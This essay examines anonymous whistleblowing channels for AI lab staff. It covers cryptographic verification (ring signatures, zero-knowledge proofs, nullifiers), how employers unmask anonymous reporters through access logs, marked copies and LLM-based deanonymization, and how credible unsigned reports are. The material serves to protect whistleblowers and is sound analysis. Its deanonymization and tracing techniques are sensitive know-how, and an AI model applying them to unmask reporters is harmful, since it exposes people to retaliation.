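Ring signatures are hard to use in practice because everyone in the ring needs a public key that readers can connect to them, and most people have none, since companies like Google manage their accounts for them. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* found only one real use, in the cryptocurrency Monero. A tool exists for people on the social network Nostr, who hold their own keys, but it has had no formal security audit and few lab employees use it. The basic scheme also hides whether two messages came from the same signer, so one person could write 20 complaints and look like 20 people. *Linkable Spontaneous Anonymous Group Signature for Ad Hoc Groups* (Liu, Wei and Wong,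 2004) solved this with a version that lets readers link two signatures by the same person without learning who it is.

Group signatures date from a 1991 scheme by Chaum and van Heyst. A manager gives each member a key in advance and can unmask anyone who misuses it. This doesn't protect an employee if the employer is the manager. A professional body might serve as manager instead, if staff trusted it to resist pressure.

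Anonymous credentials prevent the reviewer who verifies an employee from unmasking them later. They usually start with a blind signature, according to *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020). It works as if the employee sealed a random number in an envelope lined with carbon paper, and the reviewer checked the employee's badge and signed the outside, copying the signature onto the number. The employee can later prove to a forum that they hold a signed number, and the reviewer can't connect it to the badge because they never saw the number. *Anonymous credentials* describes a system of this kind called Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare and Apple already use.

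Credentials like these could have helped prevent the double signatures on "We Will Not Be Divided". The reviewer could have kept a list of who had collected a credential and given each person only one. An employer would also want that list, since it shows who was thinking of signing. The method therefore works best when most staff collect a credential as a matter of routine.

### A zero-knowledge proof, step by step

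StealthNote, a website where people post as unnamed members of their company, needs neither a reviewer nor a directory of keys. It uses "Sign in with Google" and a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind friend holds a red ball and a green ball behind their back, sometimes swaps them, and asks whether they did. Someone who sees the colours is right every time, while someone guessing has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right ten times in a row. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ without learning which is red.

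Suppose the researcher wants to post about the missing test result. In mempirate's account of the system, the steps are roughly these:

1. The researcher's browser creates a temporary pair of keys, one secret and one public.
2. The researcher signs in with a work Google account, and the browser puts the public key into a spare field of the login request.
3. Google confirms the login and returns a token, a short file containing the email address and the spare field, with Google's digital signature on it.
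4. The browser computes a proof that it holds a token with a valid Google signature, that the email address ends in the lab's domain, and that the token contains this public key. The token never leaves the researcher's computer.
5. The researcher signs the post with the temporary secret key and sends it to StealthNote along with the proof, the domain and the public key.
6. StealthNote checks the proof against Google's published key, and checks the signature on the post. Readers can check the proof for themselves.

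*StealthNote* (Lisa A., 2025) describes a version in which the spare field holds a hash of the message instead of a key. In both versions, Google can read the field and knows whose account it is, so it could name the author if it could recompute the field's contents from the published post. zkLogin, a payment system that mempirate also describes, prevents this by mixing a secret random value into the field. An employee channel would have to do the same.

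Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Guo and Chung's Nozee, a forerunner of StealthNote, took about 47 seconds to produce a proof on a laptop and used nearly 5 GB of memory. *Verified Anonymous SNS* (masaun, 2025) reported that an app based on StealthNote took under three seconds on a recent iPhone, though a web browser still took 37 seconds.

The six steps don't stop the researcher from starting again with new keys and posting as a second employee. Semaphore, a free toolkit for anonymous group messages, prevents this with a one-time tag, or "nullifier". Each member creates a secret number on joining and keeps it. When the member posts on a topic, their device hashes the secret with the topic's name to produce the tag. The proof now shows both that the secret belongs to someone on the membership list and that the tag comes from that secret. A second post on the same topic would carry the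 same tag, so the system rejects it. Posts on different topics carry different tags, so nobody can link them.

This improves on hashed email addresses because the tag depends on a secret that only the member holds, so an employer can't test its staff directory against the tag. But a person who joins twice gets two secrets and therefore two tags. To make sure each employee joins only once, somebody must keep a record of who has joined, though not of what they said.

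Skipping this step and computing the tag from the permanent account number in Google's token would let Google work out everybody's tag, because Google knows all those numbers.

### Who must still be trusted

The table lists the people or companies that could defeat each method, assuming the software works as intended and the message's contents don't reveal who wrote it.

| Method | Who could learn the author's name | Who could let in an impostor |
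|---|---|---|
| Code to a work inbox | The operator. The employer sees who received a code | The operator, or anyone who controls or imitates company email |
| Badge or document | The reviewer | The reviewer, or a good forger |
| Ring signature | Nobody | Whoever compiles the list of staff keys |
| Group signature | The manager | The manager |
| Anonymous credential | Nobody, though the issuer knows who has a credential | The issuer |
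| Google login with a zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, if the spare field includes a secret value | Google, the employer, or whoever set up the proof system |

Some proof systems start from random numbers that their creators must destroy, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Guo and Chung acknowledged that their team alone had generated Nozee's numbers. More than 400 participants jointly generated Semaphore's in 2024, and nobody can forge proofs in this way as long as at least one participant destroyed their share.

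Verification depends on trusting the employer, because the employer controls the company's accounts. It could create accounts for 50 imaginary employees and use them to publish verified posts saying that the safety test went fine. No check that relies only on company email or logins would catch this. Staff also have to trust the website's host to publish what they send, since StealthNote's host can still remove a post. They need an anonymous internet connection too, because otherwise the host can see where a post came from, no matter how good the proof is.

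### A false police account

On 21 August 2023, someone posted on Blind that they would carry out a knife attack that day at Gangnam Station in Seoul. Blind shows each user's verified workplace beside their posts, and this user's was listed as the National Police Agency. The Korea Times (2023) reported that police detained an office worker in his thirties the next morning. He had obtained the police label without needing access to a police email inbox.

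He had bought the account in July for 50,000 won, or about $40, apparently hoping to meet someone. According to Asia Business Daily's *Blind Police Account Murder Threat Post... 30-Year-Old Creator Arrested*, the seller was a 35-year-old IT worker who got past Blind's check with made-up email accounts. The seller created about 100 accounts in the names of large companies and public bodies and earned around 5 million won. Blind has since fixed the flaw.

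Fixing that flaw did not stop people from selling or lending genuine accounts. Asia Business Daily's *Blind for Buying and Selling Accounts... Impersonation Leads to 'Handcuffs', Trustworthiness 'Plummets'* found five chat rooms selling Blind accounts, including a large-company account offered for 30,000 won. Buyers included students and jobseekers. A competitor or a speculator in AI shares could afford to pay thousands of times more for an account at a frontier lab.

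Better cryptography wouldn't stop this trade either, since an employee can give a friend a secret key as easily as a password. One-time tags do limit the damage, because a buyer gets only one voice per topic and the seller loses theirs. Trapp is fairly relaxed about impostors, on the grounds that lawyers and journalists will weed out their reports later. That is reasonable for a service where someone investigates each report before acting, but on a forum that publishes immediately, screenshots of a false post can spread before anyone checks it, as they did in Seoul.

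### What a verified badge proves

Even a flawless check proves only that the writer controlled a company credential at the time, and they may have left since. More importantly, a recruiter and a safety researcher at the same lab share an email domain, and Google's domain also includes employees who have never worked on an AI model. Proof of employment doesn't show that the writer saw the test result they describe, or that they are describing it honestly.

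A channel could require a narrower credential, such as proof of belonging to the safety team, which would make it more likely that the writer knew the facts. But if the team has 20 members, the credential alone shrinks the anonymity set from the whole company to 20 people.

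## How anonymous employees are identified

To find the author of an anonymous report, an employer can usually list the people who knew the facts, then look for records that point to one of them. It rarely needs to break cryptography.

### Counting the possible authors

Take a lab with 3,000 staff, including a safety team of 40. A memo tells five members of that team to skip a test before a launch, and one of the five reports it anonymously. Each extra detail in the report shrinks the anonymity set:

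| What the report reveals | Who could have written it | Chance that a random guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| The author works at the lab | 3,000 people | 0.03% |
| The author is on the safety team | 40 people | 2.5% |
| The author read the memo | 5 people | 20% |
| The author attended a meeting about the memo with one other reader | 2 people | 50% |

The rarest detail in a report narrows down the possible sources the most. Leaving out the safety team doesn't help if the report still quotes the memo, because all five people who read it are on that team. The number of possible sources also depends on what the person trying to identify the employee knows. A newspaper reader doesn't know who received the memo and would have to suspect all 3,000 employees, but the lab can look up the five recipients.

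The five aren't equally suspect, either. Suppose one of them has complained about skipped tests before, and her manager thinks she is six times as likely to be the author as each of the other four. Her share of the suspicion is then 6/10, or 60%, even if she had nothing to do with it. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the leak that the three dismissed researchers denied concerned how well the company could monitor its Astra model. Mikita Balesni's work on that subject made him an obvious suspect.

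The most useful AI safety reports are the easiest to trace because they contain specific details, such as test scores, that labs let few people see so that competitors don't learn them. A complaint that the company is careless about safety could come from any employee, but it is too vague to investigate.

OpenAI may have automated its search for suspected leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report that the company's security team gives news stories about OpenAI to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. The system finds files or conversations that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The report relies on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the system has caught anyone. The list would also miss an employee who learned the information by word of mouth.

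### Work devices and marked copies

Employers can log which files people open, print or copy on work computers, and which websites they visit. These logs can quickly narrow a list of suspects. When the FBI looked for the source of the secret document that Reality Winner sent to The Intercept in 2017, its affidavit stated that six people had printed it. Winner was the only one of the six who had been in email contact with The Intercept from a work computer, apparently about a podcast.

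Timing can be just as revealing. If one of the memo's five readers opens it at 9:00 and the hotline receives a report about it at 9:40, the other four look much less likely to be the source.

An employer can also give each person a slightly different copy of a document and see which one leaks. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Tesla had caught a leaker by putting either one or two spaces between the sentences of an email. Each gap doubles the number of possible versions, so 12 gaps give 4,096, enough to give every employee of our lab a unique copy. Retyping the email removes the extra spaces but keeps any words or figures the employer changed. Many colour printers also add tiny yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing.

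### Writing style and personal details

Until recently, matching an anonymous text to its author took either a skilled investigator or structured data. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues showed that language models can now do much of this work cheaply. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed names and links from the forum profiles, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and about 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

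An employer might start with a known person and look for their secret account. Lermen and colleagues tested a similar approach in a larger experiment, using 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their program summarised each person's posts, found the 100 accounts most similar to a given profile, used one model to choose among them, and used a second model to check the choice. When they set the program to answer only at a confidence level where 99% of its answers would be right, it found 45% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

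Accounts are easier to identify when there are fewer candidates. At 90% accuracy, Lermen and colleagues identified 68% of accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. A lab with 3,000 staff is near the easy end of that range. The program used models from around the end of 2025, so newer models would probably do better.

These results probably overstate the danger to a careful whistleblower. People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, and the method relies mainly on what people write about, such as their jobs and interests, which a short report can leave out. In a separate test on film discussions, 3% of users whose two profiles had one film in common were identified at 90% accuracy, compared with 48% of those with ten or more in common. Someone who posts on Blind for years is therefore much easier to find than someone who sends one short report.

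The test closest to a real whistleblower's situation used transcripts of scientists describing their work to an AI interviewer. Anthropic had published the transcripts with some identifying details removed. The agent named 11 people from 33 transcripts, and Lermen and colleagues judged nine of the names correct, though they could not be certain. The scientists' specialised work identified them, just as a rare test result would identify a safety researcher.

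Other methods identify authors by their writing style. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) combines measured features of a text, such as how positive its tone is, with a language model's judgement of whether two texts share an author. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a method that runs a tournament between possible authors. With only one earlier sample from each of hundreds of candidates, it picked the right author about two-thirds of the time. That test used computer code, which lab staff often write, so an employee who leaks a script they wrote as evidence may be identified by its style.

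All of these methods sometimes name the wrong person, and they do so more often when the real author isn't on the list of suspects. Lermen and colleagues express the share of named people who are the true author as

precision = π × T / (π × T + π × M + (1 − π) × F)

Here π is the chance that the author is on the list. When the author is on the list, T is how often the method names the right person and M is how often it names the wrong one. F is how often it names someone when the author isn't on the list.

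Suppose, with invented numbers, that T is 50%, M is 2% and F is 4%. If there is a 90% chance that the author is on the list, the person named will be the true author about 95% of the time. If the chance is only 10%, perhaps because contractors and former staff also knew the facts, this falls to 57%, and the company will accuse an innocent person in more than four cases out of ten. An employer can reduce this risk by acting only on very confident matches, but an impatient manager may not do so, and may overestimate how reliable the computer's match is.

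### When the operator fails

Channel operators can expose data that users thought was never kept. In December 2018 a security researcher found data from Blind on an unprotected server. According to Gizmodo's *Blind Says Security Lapse That Exposed User Data Was 'Our Mistake'*, the data included work email addresses in plain text and passwords scrambled with an obsolete method. Blind estimated that the lapse affected the roughly 10% of its users who had logged in or signed up between 1 November and 19 December. It said the data came from temporary logs in a test system and did not reflect how its main database worked. That may well be true, but users had no way to know about the logs.

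A breach is worse when it exposes identity documents. Tea, an app on which women shared information about men, asked users for a photo of their face or ID. 404 Media's *How Tea's Founder Convinced Millions of Women to Spill Their Secrets* describes two breaches in July 2025 that exposed users' images and more than a million private conversations. Storing photos of staff badges would create a similar risk for a whistleblowing channel.

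Sometimes a design flaw in a forum is enough to expose anonymous posters. Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen found a weakness in how an anonymous forum for economists generated usernames. According to Lermen and colleagues, this let them recover the IP addresses behind 66% of posts.

An operator can also change its identity rules after people have signed up. Glassdoor, where people review their employers anonymously, bought the networking app Fishbowl in 2021 and later gave every Glassdoor user a Fishbowl account. Because Fishbowl checked identities, Glassdoor changed its terms to require verification of all users, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in *Users ditch Glassdoor, stunned by site adding real names without consent*. *Addition of Glassdoor User's Name to Profile Raises Privacy Concerns* (Smith, 2024) reports that in March 2024 a user complained that Glassdoor had added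 her name to her profile without her consent after she emailed with customer support. Glassdoor responded that it was committed to letting people post anonymously, but its terms include a warning that it "cannot guarantee your anonymity", quoted in Information Age's *Glassdoor now wants your real name and employer*.

When a user's profile includes a name, the operator holds both the name and the user's reviews, even if it doesn't display them together. A hacker or a court could get both.

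### Court orders and police searches

In the United States, a company can sue an unknown author as "John Doe" and ask the court to make the website hand over the author's email and IP addresses. It can then ask the internet provider which customer was using the IP address. Courts often want evidence that the claim has some merit before they order a website to identify an author, but this doesn't always protect the author. In 2022 a federal court in California ordered Glassdoor to identify reviewers whom the toy company Zuru wanted to sue in New Zealand.

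In March 2021, the public suspected employees of Korea Land and Housing Corporation (LH), a South Korean state developer, of speculating in land. Someone with an LH account on Blind mocked the critics, telling them to quit their own jobs if they didn't like it. Jo reported in *LH Files Complaint Against Poster of Mocking Message* that LH filed a criminal complaint for defamation, insult and obstruction of business. Three days later, police searched LH's headquarters. They had less success with Blind's operator, whose registered address didn't match its real one, as Park reported in *"If You Don't Like It, Quit" Anonymous Community TeamBlind Office 'Empty'*.

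The police also sent a warrant to Blind's US headquarters but never identified the author, according to Asia Economy's *Is Blind Really Guaranteeing Anonymity?*. This supports Blind's claim that it can't connect accounts to email addresses, but only for the time of the search. A warrant served in late 2018 could have revealed the plain-text addresses in the test system.

Police don't always need the operator's help to identify a poster. They caught the man behind the 2023 knife threat before Blind had formally answered their request. They did not disclose how they found him, and Asia Economy reported that the arrest made some users doubt that they could still criticise their employers safely. The arrest is weak evidence of what an AI lab could do, because investigators surely try harder to prevent a stabbing than to find a rude employee. Facebook told Gizmodo that it had been unable to identify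 who had posted harassing comments about an employee on Blind.

### The hunt for "John Q. Public"

In June 2016 a director of Barclays, a British bank, received a letter from "John Q. Public", who claimed to represent a shareholder. The letter raised concerns about a senior recruit and about how Jes Staley, the bank's chief executive, had handled those concerns at a previous employer. Three days later a second letter, supposedly from a group of Barclays employees, made similar allegations.

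Staley thought someone outside the bank had written the first letter out of malice. On 28 June he asked the bank's security team to find the author, according to the *Final Notice* (2018) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Senior colleagues advised him against it the next day, and the search stopped. On 8 July, compliance staff told him the allegations about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated. Staley took this to mean they no longer considered the letter a whistleblowing report, and he restarted the search without telling them.

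By 27 July the security team's contacts in the United States had traced the date, time, place and price of the postage purchase. The team then tried and failed to get video footage of the purchase, which might have shown the author's face. Nobody ever identified the author. Barclays' board learned of the search only in early 2017.

Staley did not try to find out who wrote the second letter because its writers said they were employees, whom the bank's whistleblowing policy covered. Nobody had verified this, so the claim alone gave them some protection. But he also thought the same people had probably written both letters, and the FCA pointed out that identifying who wrote the first could have exposed who wrote the second.

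The FCA fined Staley £321,200, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined him a further £321,230 (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2018). Together the fines came to about 14% of his annual pay. Barclays also took back £500,000 of his bonus, according to WealthBriefing. The regulators faulted him for a lack of due skill, care and diligence, not for intending to punish anyone. In December 2018 New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million (Bloomberg Law, *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower*, 2018).

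Barclays also had to tell UK regulators every year until the end of 2020 about any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, according to the Bank of England. This may be the most useful of the penalties for other companies to copy, because employees can't detect a secret search, and Barclays' board didn't learn of one for about six months.

### What each defence costs

An employee can make every one of these routes harder to follow, but usually at some cost to the report.

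| Route | Defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the facts | Delete exact figures and quotations, or combine several incidents into one general claim | Investigators can't easily find or check the records |
| Work devices and networks | Use a personal device and a home connection, and wait before reporting | Fewer documents as evidence, and the warning may come too late |
| Marked copies | Paraphrase the document and round its figures | The reader can't confirm that the document is genuine |
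| Writing style | Have a language model rewrite the text | The meaning may shift, and the reader may suspect a fake |
| Operator breach or court order | Use a channel that deletes its records or never learns the name | It is harder to recover an account or correct a mistaken verification |

In the memo example, an employee who quotes the memo leaves five suspects. If the employee writes instead that managers told the safety team to skip a test, there are 40. Writing that the company has skipped tests on several models this year might leave a few hundred, but a board member would have to review every recent launch instead of asking for one memo.

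Waiting a month makes an employee harder to identify, because it matters less who opened the memo that morning and the memo may have reached all 40 members of the team. But by then the lab may have released the model.

Rewriting a complaint with a language model poses a particular risk to lab staff because their employer may run the model. An OpenAI employee who asked ChatGPT to disguise a complaint about OpenAI would be sending it to OpenAI's servers. A model that runs on a personal computer avoids this, but it won't hide the facts in the complaint. Lermen and colleagues warn that even good rewriting tools leave clues in a text's content.

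A trusted intermediary could read the whole memo and give the company only a version with the identifying details removed. The company would then have good reason to ask which model and which test the memo was about. Each answer would help the company investigate but also shorten its list of suspects, so the intermediary would need to recount the people who could have written the memo before replying.

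## How far an anonymous claim is believed

Every detail that an employee removes for safety also removes a reason to believe the report. Probability theory has a simple rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a reader's mind:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75% chance that it is true. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

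### Three questions about one message

Suppose a board member at a lab receives an unsigned message claiming that managers left a failed safety test out of the summary used to decide on a release. The board member needs to know whether the writer works at the lab, whether the writer saw the test result, and whether the claim is true.

At first the board member thinks the writer is equally likely to be an employee or an outsider. The writer then passes an employment check that lets through 95% of employees and 5% of outsiders. The likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19, so the odds that the writer is an employee rise from 1:1 to 19:1, or a 95% chance.

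Recruiters pass the employment check as easily as safety researchers, so passing it is not evidence that an employee has seen the result described in the message (the likelihood ratio is 1). If one in five employees who might send such a message had seen the result, the probability that the sender had seen it is still one in five after the check.

Even a writer who saw the result could be lying, or could have missed a later retest. Suppose the claim is true 75% of the time if the writer saw the result, 20% if the writer is an employee passing on a rumour, and 5% if the writer is an outsider.

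| Evidence (each row adds to the one above) | Writer is an employee | Writer saw the result | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message alone | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| A passed employment check | 95% | 19% | 30% |
| The test's correct internal name | 99% | 79% | 63% |
| A second, independent account | Over 99% | 89% | 90% |

The employment check makes the claim more believable only by making it unlikely that the sender is an outsider. Even a check that never failed would leave the probability that the claim is true at 31%. A correct test name raises that probability much more, assuming that 80% of people who saw the result would name the test correctly and only 5% of everyone else would. The figure in the last row is based on the assumption that a second account is five times as likely to arrive if the claim is true as if it is false.

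### How investigators treat unsigned reports

Few investigators calculate odds, so researchers have run experiments to see how investigators judge anonymous and named reports. The most worrying result, from *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011), can no longer be used as evidence. The paper described an experiment with 83 experienced members of audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's accounts. They read an allegation that executives had falsified financial reports. The allegation came through either an anonymous or a named channel, and posed either a high or a low threat to the reader's own reputation. The paper reported that committee members found the anonymous version less credible and allocated fewer resources to investigating it.

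The journal retracted the paper in 2015 at Rose's request. Hunton had generated the data and, when asked, gave no evidence that they were valid. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), his university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. The notice doesn't say that Hunton invented the committee members' answers, but nobody can confirm that they are real, so the result should carry no weight. Older summaries, including one in the Journal of Accountancy, still report it.

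The evidence is better for chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audit departments and often handle such reports. In *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, Guthrie (2008) gave 47 of them and 47 deputies a case adapted from Hunton and Rose's. Each read an allegation of accounting fraud from either an anonymous or a named source, then rated its credibility and set a budget for investigating it. They rated the anonymous allegation less credible, but the budgets didn't differ significantly. Their comments suggest that they deliberately set their doubts aside.

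Guthrie's participants were different people, so the retraction doesn't affect this result. But Guthrie's comparison between diligent auditors and less willing board committees relied on Hunton's data, so it no longer holds. That leaves open how board members treat unsigned reports, which matters for labs whose safety concerns are supposed to reach a board committee.

*Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012), a later journal article, covers 79 participants, who again considered anonymous reports significantly less credible. Some participants read that the fraudster had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's controls, which would embarrass the auditors responsible for checking them. These participants found the allegation less credible but budgeted more for investigating it, whereas the 2008 summary reported no significant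 effect on budgets. In both versions, auditors were willing to investigate allegations they doubted. But the budgets were imaginary, and an investigator with 40 open cases might well leave the anonymous reports until last.

Exchanging messages with an anonymous whistleblower may remove some of the doubt about their claim. In *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, Young, Courtney and colleagues (2020) asked investigators to judge simulated exchanges with a whistleblower. Investigators found anonymous whistleblowers less credible than named ones when the whistleblower could only send a report, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the two sides could write back and forth. Investigators also set aside similar amounts to look into anonymous and named reports.

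This is encouraging but not conclusive. A gap that isn't statistically significant may still exist, and the participants read someone else's questions instead of asking their own. The lead researcher also had a stake in the idea, having proposed exactly this kind of system in *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system* (Young, 2015).

### How often anonymous reports prove true

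Company records show what investigators conclude, unlike the experiments, which measure what they think before they start. NAVEX, which sells ethics hotlines and report-management software, publishes figures from its customers every year. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median substantiation rate, the share of investigated reports that turned out wholly or partly true, was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones.

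NAVEX has a commercial interest in making anonymous reports look worthwhile. The gap is easier to believe because it runs against that interest, but the employers decided which reports about them were true.

An investigator is right, on average, to trust an anonymous report a little less than a named one. But anonymous reports make up 55% of the total at the median organisation. If that share also holds for investigated reports, 100 of them would include about 19 true anonymous reports and 22 true named ones, so an investigator who dismissed every anonymous report would miss nearly half of the true ones. The auditors who doubted the anonymous allegation but still funded the investigation therefore acted sensibly.

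Some of the gap arises because people choose anonymity more often for claims that are hard to prove. In NAVEX's data, 40% of discrimination reports are anonymous, and investigators substantiate 32% of all discrimination reports. For data privacy reports, the figures are 8% and 74%. Even if anonymity made no difference within any of NAVEX's 24 report types, the different mix of types would produce substantiation rates of about 54% for named reports and 49% for anonymous ones. That accounts for roughly 5 of the gap's 16 percentage points, though the comparison is inexact because NAVEX's headline rates are medians across organisations.

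Unanswered questions probably explain another part of the gap. At the median organisation, anonymous reporters went back to the system at least once for only 31% of their reports. Investigators may also widen the gap by stopping sooner when they expect to find nothing. NAVEX's figures can't separate these causes. They also leave out reports that investigators closed for lack of information. If anonymous reports end that way more often, as seems likely, the share of them that investigators substantiate is lower than 34%.

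These figures are a poor guide to how often an AI researcher's warning would be true. Nearly half of the reports concern workplace conduct, and more come from retailers and healthcare providers than from any other industries. Product quality and safety is the category closest to a report of a failed safety test. Investigators substantiated 69% of the reports in that category, but it makes up less than 1% of the total.

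### The food-delivery hoax

In early January 2026, someone with a new Reddit account claimed to be a software engineer about to quit a food-delivery company, which they did not name. They alleged that the company slowed down ordinary orders to make priority delivery look faster, gave drivers a "desperation score", and hid the best-paid orders from drivers who seemed willing to accept anything. The post received about 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it drew more than 36 million views on X.

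Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how Casey Newton, a technology journalist, exposed the hoax. He contacted the poster, who replied nine minutes later. When Newton said he needed to verify the poster's identity, the poster sent a photo of an Uber Eats staff badge with the name hidden. The next morning the poster sent an 18-page technical paper about the system behind the desperation score, marked confidential and full of charts and formulas.

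Newton believed the paper at first because he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. But it supported every claim in the post, including one about evading regulators that had no place in a paper on software design. It also became increasingly outrageous, ending with a proposal to listen for crying through drivers' phones. The author told Newton that other reporters had the document too, which put pressure on him to publish quickly. The author answered "Not really" when Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could help him understand it.

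Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect a watermark that Google's tools embed in the images they generate. The result indicated that Google AI had made or edited most or all of the image. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the author said goodbye and deleted the messaging account a few hours later. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company also found mistakes in the paper and told Newton that companies don't put sinister plans in writing like this.

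Reddit users also noticed that the post was in much better English than the author's replies to comments. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* reported that The Verge, another technology publication, had received a badge that read "Uber Eats" instead of "Uber". But *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026) reported that some news outlets had already lent the allegations credibility. Jones thinks the post spread so far partly because many people already believed that algorithms were secretly cheating them.

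Newton wrote that for most of his career he would have found such a document highly credible, because it would have taken so long to fake. Suppose 60% of real insiders could supply one. If only 1% of hoaxers would take the trouble to forge one, the likelihood ratio is 60 and the document is strong evidence. If AI lets half of them produce one in minutes, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the document is very weak evidence.

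The author never proved that they worked anywhere, so a channel that required a company login would probably have stopped this hoax. It wouldn't have stopped someone with a bought or borrowed account. A verified badge next to the post might have made the forged paper more convincing, since readers tend to treat proof of employment as evidence that the poster's other claims are true.

### What makes an unsigned report convincing

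A document attached to a report is now weaker evidence than a pointer to a record that the author doesn't control, because a forger can invent a convincing log but can't put it on the lab's servers. If an employee gives the date of a test and the version of the model, a board member can ask for the original log. A journalist usually can't check the servers, so a newspaper may struggle to tell a precise insider from a vague outsider, which a board could do in an afternoon. However, giving the date and version also narrows the group of people who could have written the report.

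A second source helps a lot if it is independent. Two independent accounts with a likelihood ratio of 4 each give a combined ratio of 16, but if the second person only heard the story from the first, the combined ratio stays close to 4. Press reports citing several unnamed lab employees are stronger evidence than those citing one, though readers can rarely tell whether the sources had talked to each other. Sealing each report until a second employee describes the same problem, as Trapp's system does, at least prevents the second employee from copying the first report.

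A report can be useful even when the person making it heard about the problem from someone else. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues) analysed more than two million internal reports at publicly traded US companies. Managers were more likely to find second-hand reports credible, and to act on them, than first-hand ones. One possible reason is that people pass on a colleague's story only when they find it convincing. However, the study measured managers' beliefs, which could have been wrong.

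An investigator can test what the person making a claim knows without asking for a name. For the missing test result, the investigator might ask which other tests ran that day, then compare the answer with the log. An AI model can generate a fluent answer but doesn't have access to the lab's private records. Ideally, the question would be about something that dozens of employees know, because one that only two people could answer would effectively identify the person.

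Young cites email research that found that unexpected silence makes people suspicious of the other person's intentions. An employee who waits for a safe moment to log in may therefore look evasive. Young recommends that investigators allow a reasonable period for a reply and never ask for one at a specific time. This protects the employee and gives the investigator less reason to be suspicious of a two-day gap.

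### Fairness to the accused

Anonymous reporting puts the people it accuses at a disadvantage. Young traces one objection to Elliston, who argued in 1982 that anyone accused of wrongdoing should have the right to confront their accuser. A manager who doesn't know who made the report can't point out that its author has a grudge or wasn't in the room. Investigators can't weigh the author's motives or integrity either. Someone who lies anonymously also runs little risk of punishment.

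The usual reply is that an anonymous report should start an investigation but never decide its outcome. If a board member obtains the log of a failed test, the manager can respond to the log, and it no longer matters who reported the test or whether they held a grudge. This works well for most safety claims, which concern records, but much less well for allegations about what someone said in a private conversation. If the only support for such an allegation is an unnamed person's word, the fair result is to close the case, even though some of these allegations will be true.

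Giving the accused enough detail to respond can also expose the reporter. A manager who hears that someone objected to the summary on Tuesday may remember who was there. Investigators can reduce this risk by collecting the records first and asking the manager about those, but they can't always avoid it.

An unsubstantiated report can still be honest. Half of the named reports in NAVEX's data were unsubstantiated too, and most of the people who made them presumably weren't lying. Employees misunderstand things, or see one part of a decision and miss the reason for it. In the example at the start of this section, an honest researcher could have seen the failed test but not the successful retest a week later. A private question from an investigator would clear this up with little harm to anyone.

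A public post is much harder to correct. The Reddit hoax didn't name DoorDash, but its chief executive felt he had to deny it, and the company published an article explaining how it differed from the company in the post. In Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026), a DoorDash executive said the company would have responded the same way even if it had known the post was fake. The denials were true, but readers could learn very little from them because a guilty company would probably have issued them too.

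Fake reports also take time away from real ones. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Newton that fabricators can now overwhelm reporters with evidence good enough to need checking. The same could happen to a lab's safety channel if anyone online could write to it. An employment check would sharply cut the number of fakes. It could also let the channel block a member who repeatedly submits forgeries without learning their name.

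## How company ethics hotlines handle a report

The modern company hotline grew out of the collapse of Enron, an American energy company, in 2001. That August Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, sent an unsigned letter to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, warning that accounting scandals could bring the company down. She soon gave her name and met him. Lay passed the matter to a law firm that had advised Enron on some of the deals she questioned. The firm saw no need for a wider investigation, and Enron went bankrupt in December.

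Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 301 requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to set up a way for employees to confidentially and anonymously raise concerns about accounting or auditing. Committee members must be independent of management, and they can hire their own advisers. Watkins had no anonymous way to reach independent directors, and the chairman chose who investigated her concerns.

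The rule covers only accounting and auditing at listed companies, so it would rarely help someone reporting a failed safety test. But most large companies now accept reports about almost any kind of misconduct. California also requires large AI developers to run an anonymous internal process for reporting some safety concerns.

### From web form to outcome

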